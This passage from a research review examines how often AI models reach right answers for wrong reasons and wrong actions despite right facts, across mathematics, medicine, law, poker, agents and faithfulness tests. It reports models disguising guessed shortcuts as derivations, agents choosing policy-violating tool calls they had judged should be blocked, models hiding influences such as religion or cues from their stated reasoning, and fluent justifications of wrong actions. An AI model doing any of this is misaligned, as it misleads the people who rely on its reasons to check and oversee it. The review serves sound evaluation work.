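A detector that misses some shortcuts and flags some legitimate solutions will report the wrong rate, but if you know how often it makes each mistake, you can correct for them. The solutions it flags are the shortcuts it catches plus its false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

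true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

On the expert-graded sample, the detector caught 63 of 103 shortcuts (61.2%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 legitimate solutions (16.8%). Overall, it flagged 32.4% of the sample. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of (32.4 − 16.8) ÷ (61.2 − 16.8), or about 35%. This necessarily matches the experts' rate, because the error rates come from the same solutions.

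The real test is whether the correction works elsewhere:

| Solutions | Flagged | "Corrected" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 2.2% | −33% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3% | −10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | −6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 12% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the detector's error rates must be different on easy problems. It flags only 2.2% of all textbook solutions, so it can't be wrongly flagging 16.8% of the legitimate ones. The error rates don't carry over between models either, even to Gemini, which wrote some of the graded solutions. One likely cause is that the researchers added extra solutions to the sample that an early detector had flagged, which also brought in more of the legitimate solutions that a detector tends to flag.

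Ren and colleagues repeatedly claim that all their rates are lower bounds, because the detector misses more shortcuts than it wrongly flags. That was true in the expert-graded sample, but it depends on how common shortcuts are. With the error rates above, misses and false alarms balance when about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut. If only 10 solutions in 100 do, the detector misses about 4 and wrongly flags about 15, so the reported rate is too high. The detector flagged fewer than 30% of solutions from seven of the eleven models, so for those models the lower-bound claim doesn't follow from these error counts.

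The researchers also offer better evidence. Experts confirmed 62.6% of the early detector's flags and found a shortcut in 20.7% of the solutions it had passed. Including extra flagged solutions doesn't distort these two figures. Using the figures for each subject, the researchers raised their estimates for the three models that wrote the sampled solutions from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The reported rates for those models on hard problems may therefore well be too low. This correction doesn't transfer to easy problems either, because the overall figures would raise 2.2% to about 22%, which is hard to believe of textbook exercises.

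So "lower bound" reasonably describes some of the rates but is unsupported for the rest. To settle the question, experts would need to grade a fresh sample at each level of difficulty and report the detector's mistakes separately for right and wrong answers. The existing counts combine the two, so nobody can use them to correct the range of 8.2% to 44.1%.

### What happens when the instructions forbid shortcuts

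The researchers also tried to discourage shortcuts. They gave 336 hard problems to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first with an ordinary request to show the reasoning and then with four stricter instructions. All four let the model decline if it couldn't find a rigorous solution.

| Instruction | Right answers | Right, no shortcut | Right, with shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
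| Ordinary request | 41.5% | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Explain how the solution will be graded | 39.8% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first, then label each step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

The list of forbidden shortcuts roughly halved the number of right answers that used a shortcut and left the number of right answers without a shortcut unchanged. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly used shortcuts where they couldn't produce a derivation. If the models could have derived those answers, forbidding shortcuts should have increased the number of right answers without one.

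The strictest instruction was too strict. It lowered the share of right answers by 8.2 percentage points, and 3.4 of those points were answers reached without a shortcut. Most of that 3.4-point loss came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose right answers without a shortcut fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed. The accuracy figure doesn't show that wrong answers also fell, from 58.5% to 44.2%, because the models often declined to answer when they would otherwise have been wrong.

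The fall in shortcuts may be smaller than it looks. The detector can check only what a model writes, and a model might write up a guess as a derivation if guesses earn no credit. The researchers let the models decline to answer, partly to make this less likely.

### Medicine

In medicine, remembering the answer is often the proper method. A doctor doesn't derive the fact that azithromycin isn't a penicillin. When Ren and colleagues tried an uncalibrated version of their detector on general-knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions because the questions required recall. Medical studies therefore check whether the reasons are clinically correct.

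*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* measures this with 108 questions from the Spanish residency examination. Four open models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A larger model compared those reasons with physicians' commentaries. The study counts a right answer as having a wrong reason if the model rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason.

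| Model | Right answers | With an unsound rejection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% |

One question describes a former smoker with lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen, a sign known as clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but its explanation ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the false ground that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing. According to the physician's commentary, the other conditions can cause clubbing, but not so suddenly. A student reading the explanation would learn something untrue, even if the reason for choosing cancer was good.

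This definition tends to produce high rates because every rejected option is another chance to make a mistake. The grader also counted vague and unsupported reasons as wrong, as well as false ones. It misread some negatively worded items, including one about diabetic kidney disease, where an option stated that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. The models and the physician all rejected this option because such loss is likely, but the grader marked that reason wrong for three of the four models. No physician checked the grading, so the true rates may be lower.

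On average, the models' confidence in right answers with an unsound rejection was between 0.4 percentage points lower and 2.0 points higher than in right answers without one, so a hospital couldn't use confidence to decide which explanations need checking. Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma-3-27B got 77% of these questions right when it only had to pick an option, but 62% when it had to explain each one. The rate for explained answers may therefore not apply to a model that normally answers without explaining.

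The study also cites Jin and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, gave flawed rationales for over a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly. That figure is often useful as history, but the model is several generations old.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, scored models' reasoning on 500 difficult questions from MedThink-Bench. Medical experts judged which reasoning steps were necessary and how many of them appeared in the model's explanation. MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score, 0.759 out of 1, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, and a lower reasoning score.

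The correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores averaged 0.44, about half of the 0.85 in the study of inpatient diagnoses described earlier. But short explanations lose points for completeness, as false ones do, so o3 may have scored lower for leaving out steps. Zhou and colleagues describe right answers that came from flawed reasoning, but their scores cover all answers and don't show how often the right ones had flawed reasoning.

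### Law

Four recent legal studies are easy to mistake for evidence about right outcomes with wrong reasons. Their headline figures all measure something else.

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons that actually drive a model's verdicts. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), explains the method. The researchers picked ten phrases in a case description, hid them in every possible combination, and measured how the model's score for a verdict changed. They then calculated how much each phrase or group of phrases raised or lowered the score. Legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases should matter.

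In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly gave "assault" as the verdict for Andy. But the phrase "with a shovel", which describes what Bob did, raised the score for that verdict by 0.93, about twice as much as "slightly injured" did. Only 41.5% of the total influence came from patterns that the experts' labels allowed. In a robbery case, the model's output went from "robbery" to "not mentioned" when only the victim's occupation changed, from judge to programmer.

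Across the models and datasets, over half of the influence came from patterns that should not have mattered. This percentage is a share of influence within decisions, not the share of decisions that were right for the wrong reason. The researchers chose the cases at random instead of selecting right verdicts, and they didn't grade any stated reasons. The four models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Still, the axe case is a clear example of a right verdict that depended partly on the wrong person's actions.

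In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of freedom of expression. Three law students rated how fully the model's reasoning covered the steps in the court's assessment. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08. The researchers conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of legal reasoning.

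The data don't support much of a conclusion either way. The students rated reasoning from 22 cases, and the model was wrong in about five of them. Nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, and the students' agreement on the exact score was barely better than chance. Such ratings would correlate only weakly with anything. The accuracy figures are more informative. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always predicted "violation" would have scored 77%. GPT-5.4 scored between 77% and 82%, depending on its instructions. Its right predictions are therefore weak evidence that it applied the law correctly, but the study doesn't report how many of them had a wrong reason.

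In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) had models write judicial analysis based on American court opinions. More than 60% of all outputs contained invalid arguments. The models had to argue both sides of a dispute, so there is no separate figure for outputs with the right outcome.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its dataset, LEGIT, breaks 24,406 Korean judgments into issues and sub-issues. For example, whether an insurer has to pay may depend on whether a death was accidental, which may depend on whether the person choked. When a model was right about every sub-issue it discussed, it reached the right conclusion on the larger issue 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When it was wrong about at least one, it still reached the right conclusion 21% to 34% of the time.

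This shows that a legal conclusion can be right even when the argument for it contains a mistake. The 34% is the share of flawed arguments that reached a right conclusion. To work out how many right conclusions had a flawed argument, you would also need to know how often the models got a sub-issue wrong. If they rarely did, few of their right conclusions would have a flawed argument.

### Puzzles and other languages

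ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a model judged the reasoning in 480 attempts separately from the result. In 38% of the attempts, either the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, or the answer was wrong but the reasoning was sound. The share that were right for the wrong reason is therefore at most 38%.

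*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports these cases separately for OpenAI's o3 on the same kind of puzzle. In seven test settings, between 6.3% and 33.3% of the right grids came with an incorrect rule. The highest rate is probably based on very few grids, because all the percentages in that setting are multiples of one ninth.

Other right grids came with a rule that worked but wasn't the one the puzzle was meant to teach. In the setting with the lowest rate of incorrect rules, 6.3% of right grids had an incorrect rule and 20.9% had an unintended one, for a total of 27.2%. An unintended rule explains the puzzle at hand well enough, but it may fail on the next one.

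Ovalle and colleagues ran their test of whether the reasoning supports the answer on six models in six languages, with another model as the reader. Over all answers, right and wrong, the reasoning failed to support the answer in 0.9% to 13.3% of cases. They also give the rate for wrong answers, which makes it possible to work out the rate for right ones. Llama 4 Scout answered 87.06% of the English questions correctly. Its reasoning failed the test in 2.61% of all its answers and 10.85% of its wrong ones:

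(2.61 − 0.1294 × 10.85) ÷ 0.8706 = about 1.4% of right answers

The same calculation for Korean gives about 8.9%. Some of this difference may come from translation, because the researchers translated the Korean reasoning into English before testing it, and they report checking for translation errors only in 30 Spanish examples. The rates are lower than those in other studies largely because the test doesn't check whether the reasoning is true.

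### Why the rates differ

| Study | Result | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, by difficulty | 2.2%, 28.3%, 37.4% | All solutions | A shortcut in place of a derivation |
| Ren and colleagues, by model | 8.2–44.1% | Right answers | A shortcut in place of a derivation |
| *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* | 13–38% | Right answers | At least one option rejected on unsound grounds |
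| Jin and colleagues | Over a third | Right answers | A flawed rationale |
| Zhou and colleagues | Scores, no rate | All answers | Necessary steps that appear in the explanation |
| Chen and colleagues | Over half | Influence on the verdict | Patterns that should not have mattered |
| Raina and colleagues | 4.27 and 4.20 out of 5 | Right and wrong predictions | How fully the reasoning covers the legal steps |
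| Han and colleagues | Over 60% | All outputs | Invalid arguments |
| Lee and colleagues | 21–34% | Issues with a sub-issue wrong | A right conclusion despite the mistake |
| *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* | 38% | All attempts | Reasoning and result that disagree, in either direction |
| *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* | 6.3–33.3% | Right answers | An incorrect rule |
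| Ovalle and colleagues | 0.9–13.3% | All answers | Reasoning that doesn't support the answer |

A stricter grader can nearly double the rate, even when the denominator and written definition stay the same. Ren and colleagues had three models examine a sample of 300 solutions with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Counting only the solutions that all three flagged gave a rate of 22.0%. A ten-point difference between two studies could therefore come entirely from the choice of grader.

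Difficulty also has a large effect, at least on shortcuts, because a model that can easily derive an answer has little need to guess. The type of answer seems to matter too. The detector flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a set of very hard physics problems, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula. They didn't test this experimentally, but it fits the human rights cases, which had only two possible answers, one of which was right 77% of the time.

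Weaker models take shortcuts more often when they are stuck, and the smallest model in the Spanish study had the highest rate of unsound rejections. Newer versions also tend to take fewer shortcuts. In a comparison that used the same outside judge for each model family, the rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. One exception is Claude Opus 4.8, which took shortcuts in 35.2% of its solutions after the rate had fallen to 20.4% for Opus 4.7.

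Stronger models' shortcuts lead to right answers more often. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many problems as GPT-5.2 and took fewer shortcuts, but 21.0% of its right answers involved a shortcut, compared with 19.0% for GPT-5.2. Ren and colleagues write that this share grows steeply as models weaken, but in their results the increase is mainly in the two weakest models, and the other nine show no clear trend.

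A clinic that wants to know how often its own model prescribes the right drug for a wrong reason needs to grade the reasons given for a sample of the model's right prescriptions, using a definition of a wrong reason that suits its purpose. It can't take the rate from any of these studies. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 out of 100 right prescriptions had a wrong reason, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 6% to 17%.

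## Wrong actions, with right reasons or persuasive wrong ones

Suppose a model prescribes amoxicillin to the strep patient with the penicillin allergy. It might write that amoxicillin is not a penicillin, which is false, and anyone who believed it would make the same mistake. Or it might note the severe allergy, add that amoxicillin is the standard drug, and prescribe it. Everything it wrote would then be true, so correcting its facts wouldn't help, because the model failed to act on the allergy it had noted.

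These two failures need different repairs, but a single response often doesn't show which one occurred.

### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, including how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or examination findings. They ran these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. Each of the 960 responses contained an explanation followed by one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor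 within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies, but this is a poor estimate of how often it misjudges emergencies in general. The figure comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough, 28 were to the asthma attack. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that the 16 conditions barely changed the advice, so the researchers had not really tested the service 960 times. ChatGPT Health also sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, which the 52% leaves out.

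The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised, which together with his other results points to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then noted that he could still speak in full sentences and advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

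Ramaswamy and colleagues give examples of this contradiction but do not count them. Their supplement includes ten extracts from responses that were not urgent enough, but they do not report how many of the 33 such responses named the danger. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says the tool "often" recognized dangerous findings and still reassured the patient, but the study gives no number to support this.

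The asthma response may show bad reasoning rather than a failure to act on a right reason. The model also wrote that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure, and its advice follows from that judgment, so it may simply have given the carbon dioxide too little weight. Some of the ketoacidosis responses are closer to such a failure, because the model named the condition, which is an emergency by definition, and still recommended waiting. But it may not have known that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. Asking it that separately would help to tell the two explanations apart.

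### Replies and retests

OpenAI told Pulse, a British medical news site, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the chatbot to choose one category excludes the hedged advice it might otherwise give.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the study's 60 cases to six other models. They could not retest ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. On the four emergency cases, the results depended heavily on the format:

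| Format | Emergency advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter as the answer | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, one letter as the answer | 21% |
| Patient-style wording, free-text answer | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because in every one of those free-text answers the model told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to fit this advice into one of the four categories, and they put it under "24 to 48 hours".

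In an asthma scenario that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, free text had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. So a model can give the right advice in free text but pick the wrong letter, and an evaluator who sees only the letter will conclude that it missed the emergency.

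These results come from other models, so they don't refute the original study, but they show that its headline rate could change with the answer format. The rate also depends on which versions of a case the researchers count. ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergency cases wrong in the basic versions, while the 52% headline rate comes from pooling all 16 variants.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later test of newer chatbots, scored recognition of warning signs separately from advice. Of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 high-risk respiratory responses, 44 fully recognized the warning signs and 4 gave advice that was not urgent enough. The figures were 39 and 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 34 and 11 for Grok 4.1. These totals still don't show how many responses recognized the signs but gave the wrong advice, which an evaluator needs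 to report. ChatGPT-5.5's 4 errors could all be among the 6 responses that didn't fully recognize the signs, or all among the 44 that did.

### Errors in a poker game

Poker makes the separation easier, because a program can check each step. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 play Texas Hold'em and write four lines before each move:

- its equity, meaning the share of the pot its hand should win on average
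- the pot odds, meaning the share of the final pot it would have to pay to stay in
- a rule, which the prompt supplied: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call
- its decision

Wang compared each decision with the one that a similar rule gives when a simulation calculates the equity. Of 2,032 decisions, 1,928 followed the format, and 731 of those differed from the reference. Wang could classify 653 of these errors, and ran the same test on DeepSeek-Reasoner:

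| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input: the stated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule: the decision didn't follow from the model's own figures | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

A wrong input gives a wrong action for a wrong reason. In the other kind of failure, the model writes down the inputs it needs but misapplies the rule. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised, because its equity exceeded the pot odds by far more than 0.05. Haiku called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

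All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were more cautious than the rule prescribed. Trouble comparing numbers alone should have produced errors in both directions. Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about hand quality. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

Haiku's caution was not necessarily bad poker, because the rule ignores how opponents might respond to a raise. Wang uses the rule as a fixed reference, not as the best strategy. But Haiku's decisions did often contradict the figures and rule it had just written. Wang argues that the breakdown of errors doesn't depend on the reference being correct. That holds for the check on misapplied rules, but the reference determined which decisions counted as errors.

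Haiku's move differed from its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases. When a program tried to infer the decision from free-flowing reasoning, it reported mismatches in 26.4% of cases, mostly because it treated options the model had mentioned and rejected as the decision. Anyone looking for contradictions between a reason and an action should have the model state its decision on a separate line.

### Agents that have the facts and choose badly

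Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, measured all four combinations of right and wrong facts and actions. They gave 18 systems 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. Each system chose the next action from a list and also answered factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. It handled each question independently, without seeing the others or its answers to them. GPT-6.1, the most accurate, had these results:

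| GPT-6.1, share of all situations | Every fact right | At least one fact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | 84.4% | 4.0% |
| **Wrong action** | 9.9% | 1.7% |

About 85% of GPT-6.1's wrong actions came with every fact right (9.9 ÷ 11.6). Most errors by the six most accurate fast systems, which answer without writing out any reasoning, were also of this kind. Misreading still matters, because GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 30% of situations where it had one fact wrong, compared with about 10% where it had them all right. Most of its errors came with every fact right because it seldom gets a fact wrong.

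In the three simulated environments, between 34% and 96% of the actions marked wrong when GPT-6.1 had the facts right were as good as the ones in the answer key. The factual questions may also have left out something the decision required. The model's answers to these questions were not its stated reasons for acting, so the table shows which facts it could report when asked but doesn't show whether it used them.

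In a stronger example from customer service, Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the fast systems answered every factual question about the new record correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

The same gap can appear when a model explicitly judges the action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested three open models on simulated workplace tasks where a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy. A model could answer "block" when asked whether to allow the call, yet give that same call the highest score when choosing what to do next. This happened in 16 of 60 test cases for Qwen, 35 for Mistral and all 60 for Gemma.

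The models seem to keep track of the policy up to the moment they choose. A simple classifier using their internal activity at that moment could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones well above chance. But when the researchers altered the activity behind a model's verdict, its preference among actions hardly changed. Supplying the verdict "block" as text did change the preference strongly, so the models could use a verdict when they were given one. The study covers three models of moderate size, and it measured their preferences among possible calls instead of letting them act.

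Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall or door blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. These cases don't show how often this happens. The researchers also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. In 161 instances it switched from a good move to a worse one, and in 66 of those it answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly throughout.

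Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best move given what it appeared to believe. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the model's position had become harder to read from its internal activity. This is weaker evidence than the individual cases. The researchers had to infer what the model valued from its moves, and the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. They also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in loss may come from the better fit.

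### Fluent reasons for wrong actions

A persuasive wrong reason is most dangerous when someone relies on it to check the action. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using a program that adjusted electricity generation based on German demand data. For each of three models, they picked 20 occasions when the program had moved generation in the wrong direction and asked the model to explain why.

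| Model | Justified the wrong action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models. In their justifications, the models cited the correct demand figures and presented the action as a way to save costs, smooth out demand or follow the forecast, so checking the numbers would not have exposed the mistake. These were after-the-fact justifications by design, because the models were explaining another program's action.

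The prompt accounts for some of this. Raval and colleagues asked why the program had chosen the action and presented the choice as deliberate, which invites a defense. They did not try asking whether the action was justified. They also have no record of how they selected the 20 cases, and they wrote down their definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. That definition depends partly on demand in the following hour, which introduces some outcome bias, although the program's own calculations also had to favor a move in the other direction. The test shows that models readily defend a bad action when asked to explain it, but the rates may not apply to other prompts or cases.

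A model's confidence is no better as a warning. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they rated an emergency as less urgent. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers, so their confidence gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

### Choosing a remedy

The first step is to ask the model separately for the facts and rules that decide the case. If it gets them wrong, it needs better information. If it gets them right and still chooses the wrong action, the problem is probably in how it uses them. That conclusion is safe only when the questions cover everything the decision depends on. Even then, proving what caused the action requires the tests in the next section.

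Li and colleagues built a set of tasks that meets this condition. Each task gave the system four rules to apply in order and a history containing the facts it needed. JEV, a fast commercial system, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly but chose the right action only 79.1% of the time. When an ordinary program applied the rules to JEV's own answers, accuracy rose to 99.6%. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8% on these tasks, and most of its errors came from misreading a fact. Giving it a summary of its own answers raised its score only to 93.1%, because the summary repeated the misreadings.

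The poker results suggest the same division. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically helped Haiku, which often ignored its own figures. It would probably help DeepSeek-Reasoner less, because that model rarely ignored its figures and would probably gain more from a calculator that supplied the equity.

A program can handle the last step only when someone can write down the rules. In household tasks in a text game, where the system had to work out a plan, giving JEV the correct facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while telling it the next goal raised it by 16.3 points.

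For the strep patient, prescribing software could block every penicillin when the chart records an allergy. This would stop the amoxicillin whichever mistake the model had made. It would be a reasonable fix for the model that noted the allergy and ignored it. The model that misclassifies amoxicillin as a non-penicillin would also need the correct drug information, because it could still tell an allergic patient that the amoxicillin at home is safe to take.

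## Testing whether the stated reason produced the action

A stated reason is a claim about what caused the action, so you can test it by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the action changes. Researchers change the facts of the case, add a cue, alter the reasoning trace, or examine the model's internal activity. A reason can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Changing the facts of the case

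Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives a missed credit-card payment as its reason, without mentioning the applicant's postcode. A reviewer deletes only the missed payment and runs the model again. Then the reviewer restores the missed payment and deletes the postcode instead.

One rerun of each version isn't enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as proof for this reason. So the reviewer runs every version 100 times, including the original. The counts below are invented, and show what three different models might do:

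| Rejections in 100 runs (invented) | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Missed payment deleted | 25 | 88 | 87 |
| Postcode deleted | 89 | 35 | 88 |
| Both deleted | 24 | 33 | 22 |
| Phone number deleted | 91 | 90 | 89 |

Model X's stated reason passes the test, because deleting the missed payment sharply reduced rejections and deleting the postcode hardly changed them. Model Y's stated reason fails, because the postcode caused the rejections and the missed payment made no clear difference. For Model Z, either fact was enough for a rejection, so a reviewer who deleted only one fact at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Model Z's stated reason names a real cause but leaves out another. Deleting the phone number is a control that shows whether the model reacts to any gap in the form.

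Small differences are weak evidence of an effect. With 100 runs of each version, a drop from 90 rejections to 88 is compatible with a true change anywhere from a rise of about 7 percentage points to a fall of about 11. An edit can also change more than the reviewer intended. A form without a postcode looks incomplete, so the reviewer should also try substituting a different postcode. Even without these problems, a difference shows only that the fact affected the decision, not how the model used it. For example, Model Y might have treated the postcode as a sign of low income.

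Some influences on a model's decisions are too small to detect in a single case but still affect many people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such influences in loan, hiring and university admission decisions by seven models. A language model suggested factors that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. Random variation should flip decisions about equally often in each direction, so a clear surplus in one direction is evidence that the factor mattered. They called an influence hidden if the models cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

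Two applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

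The hidden influences the researchers found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, so the financial reasons may well have been the real ones for most applicants. To check the method, the researchers told a Gemma model to apply certain biases and conceal them, and the method found 85% of these. They discarded 42% of the suggested factors because the edits meant to test them also changed something else.

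Small changes to the input can also make the stated reason incoherent without changing the answer, which is another sign that the two are only loosely connected.

### Adding a cue

A researcher can also add a possible cause instead of removing one. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a cue such as "I think the answer is B", and keeps the cases where the answer changes to B. If the answer doesn't change, the researcher can't use that case to judge the stated reason. When the answer does change to B and the reason doesn't mention the cue, the reason has probably left out something that influenced the answer. A reason that mentions the cue passes the test, but it could still omit other influences.

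A model's answer can also change by chance when a hint is added. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected questions that small models had answered wrongly without a hint and correctly with one. When they asked the questions again without the hint, the models got 59% of them right.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then became more likely to answer "(A)" on the next question, and they justified that answer without mentioning the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint from the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned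 it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild is not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) found unfaithful reasons without planting a cue. The researchers asked models such as GPT-4o both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model argued for "yes" both times, which can't be right. The researchers needed both answers to spot the problem, because each argument looked coherent by itself and either answer alone could have been an ordinary mistake.

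Results for a much newer model are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's trace and judges whether a cue influenced the answer. When the cue was a patient's opinion on a health question, it shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. The influence was harder to detect than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the traces were equally long. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did, so a reviewer who can see both the trace and the final answer should check both. Across all the tests, Astra scored lower than Sol mostly because its traces were shorter, and some were nearly empty.

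Cue tests work only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models follow cues less often as they become more capable, which leaves these tests with little to measure. OpenAI reports a cue test only if the cue has a detectable effect in at least 10% of cases.

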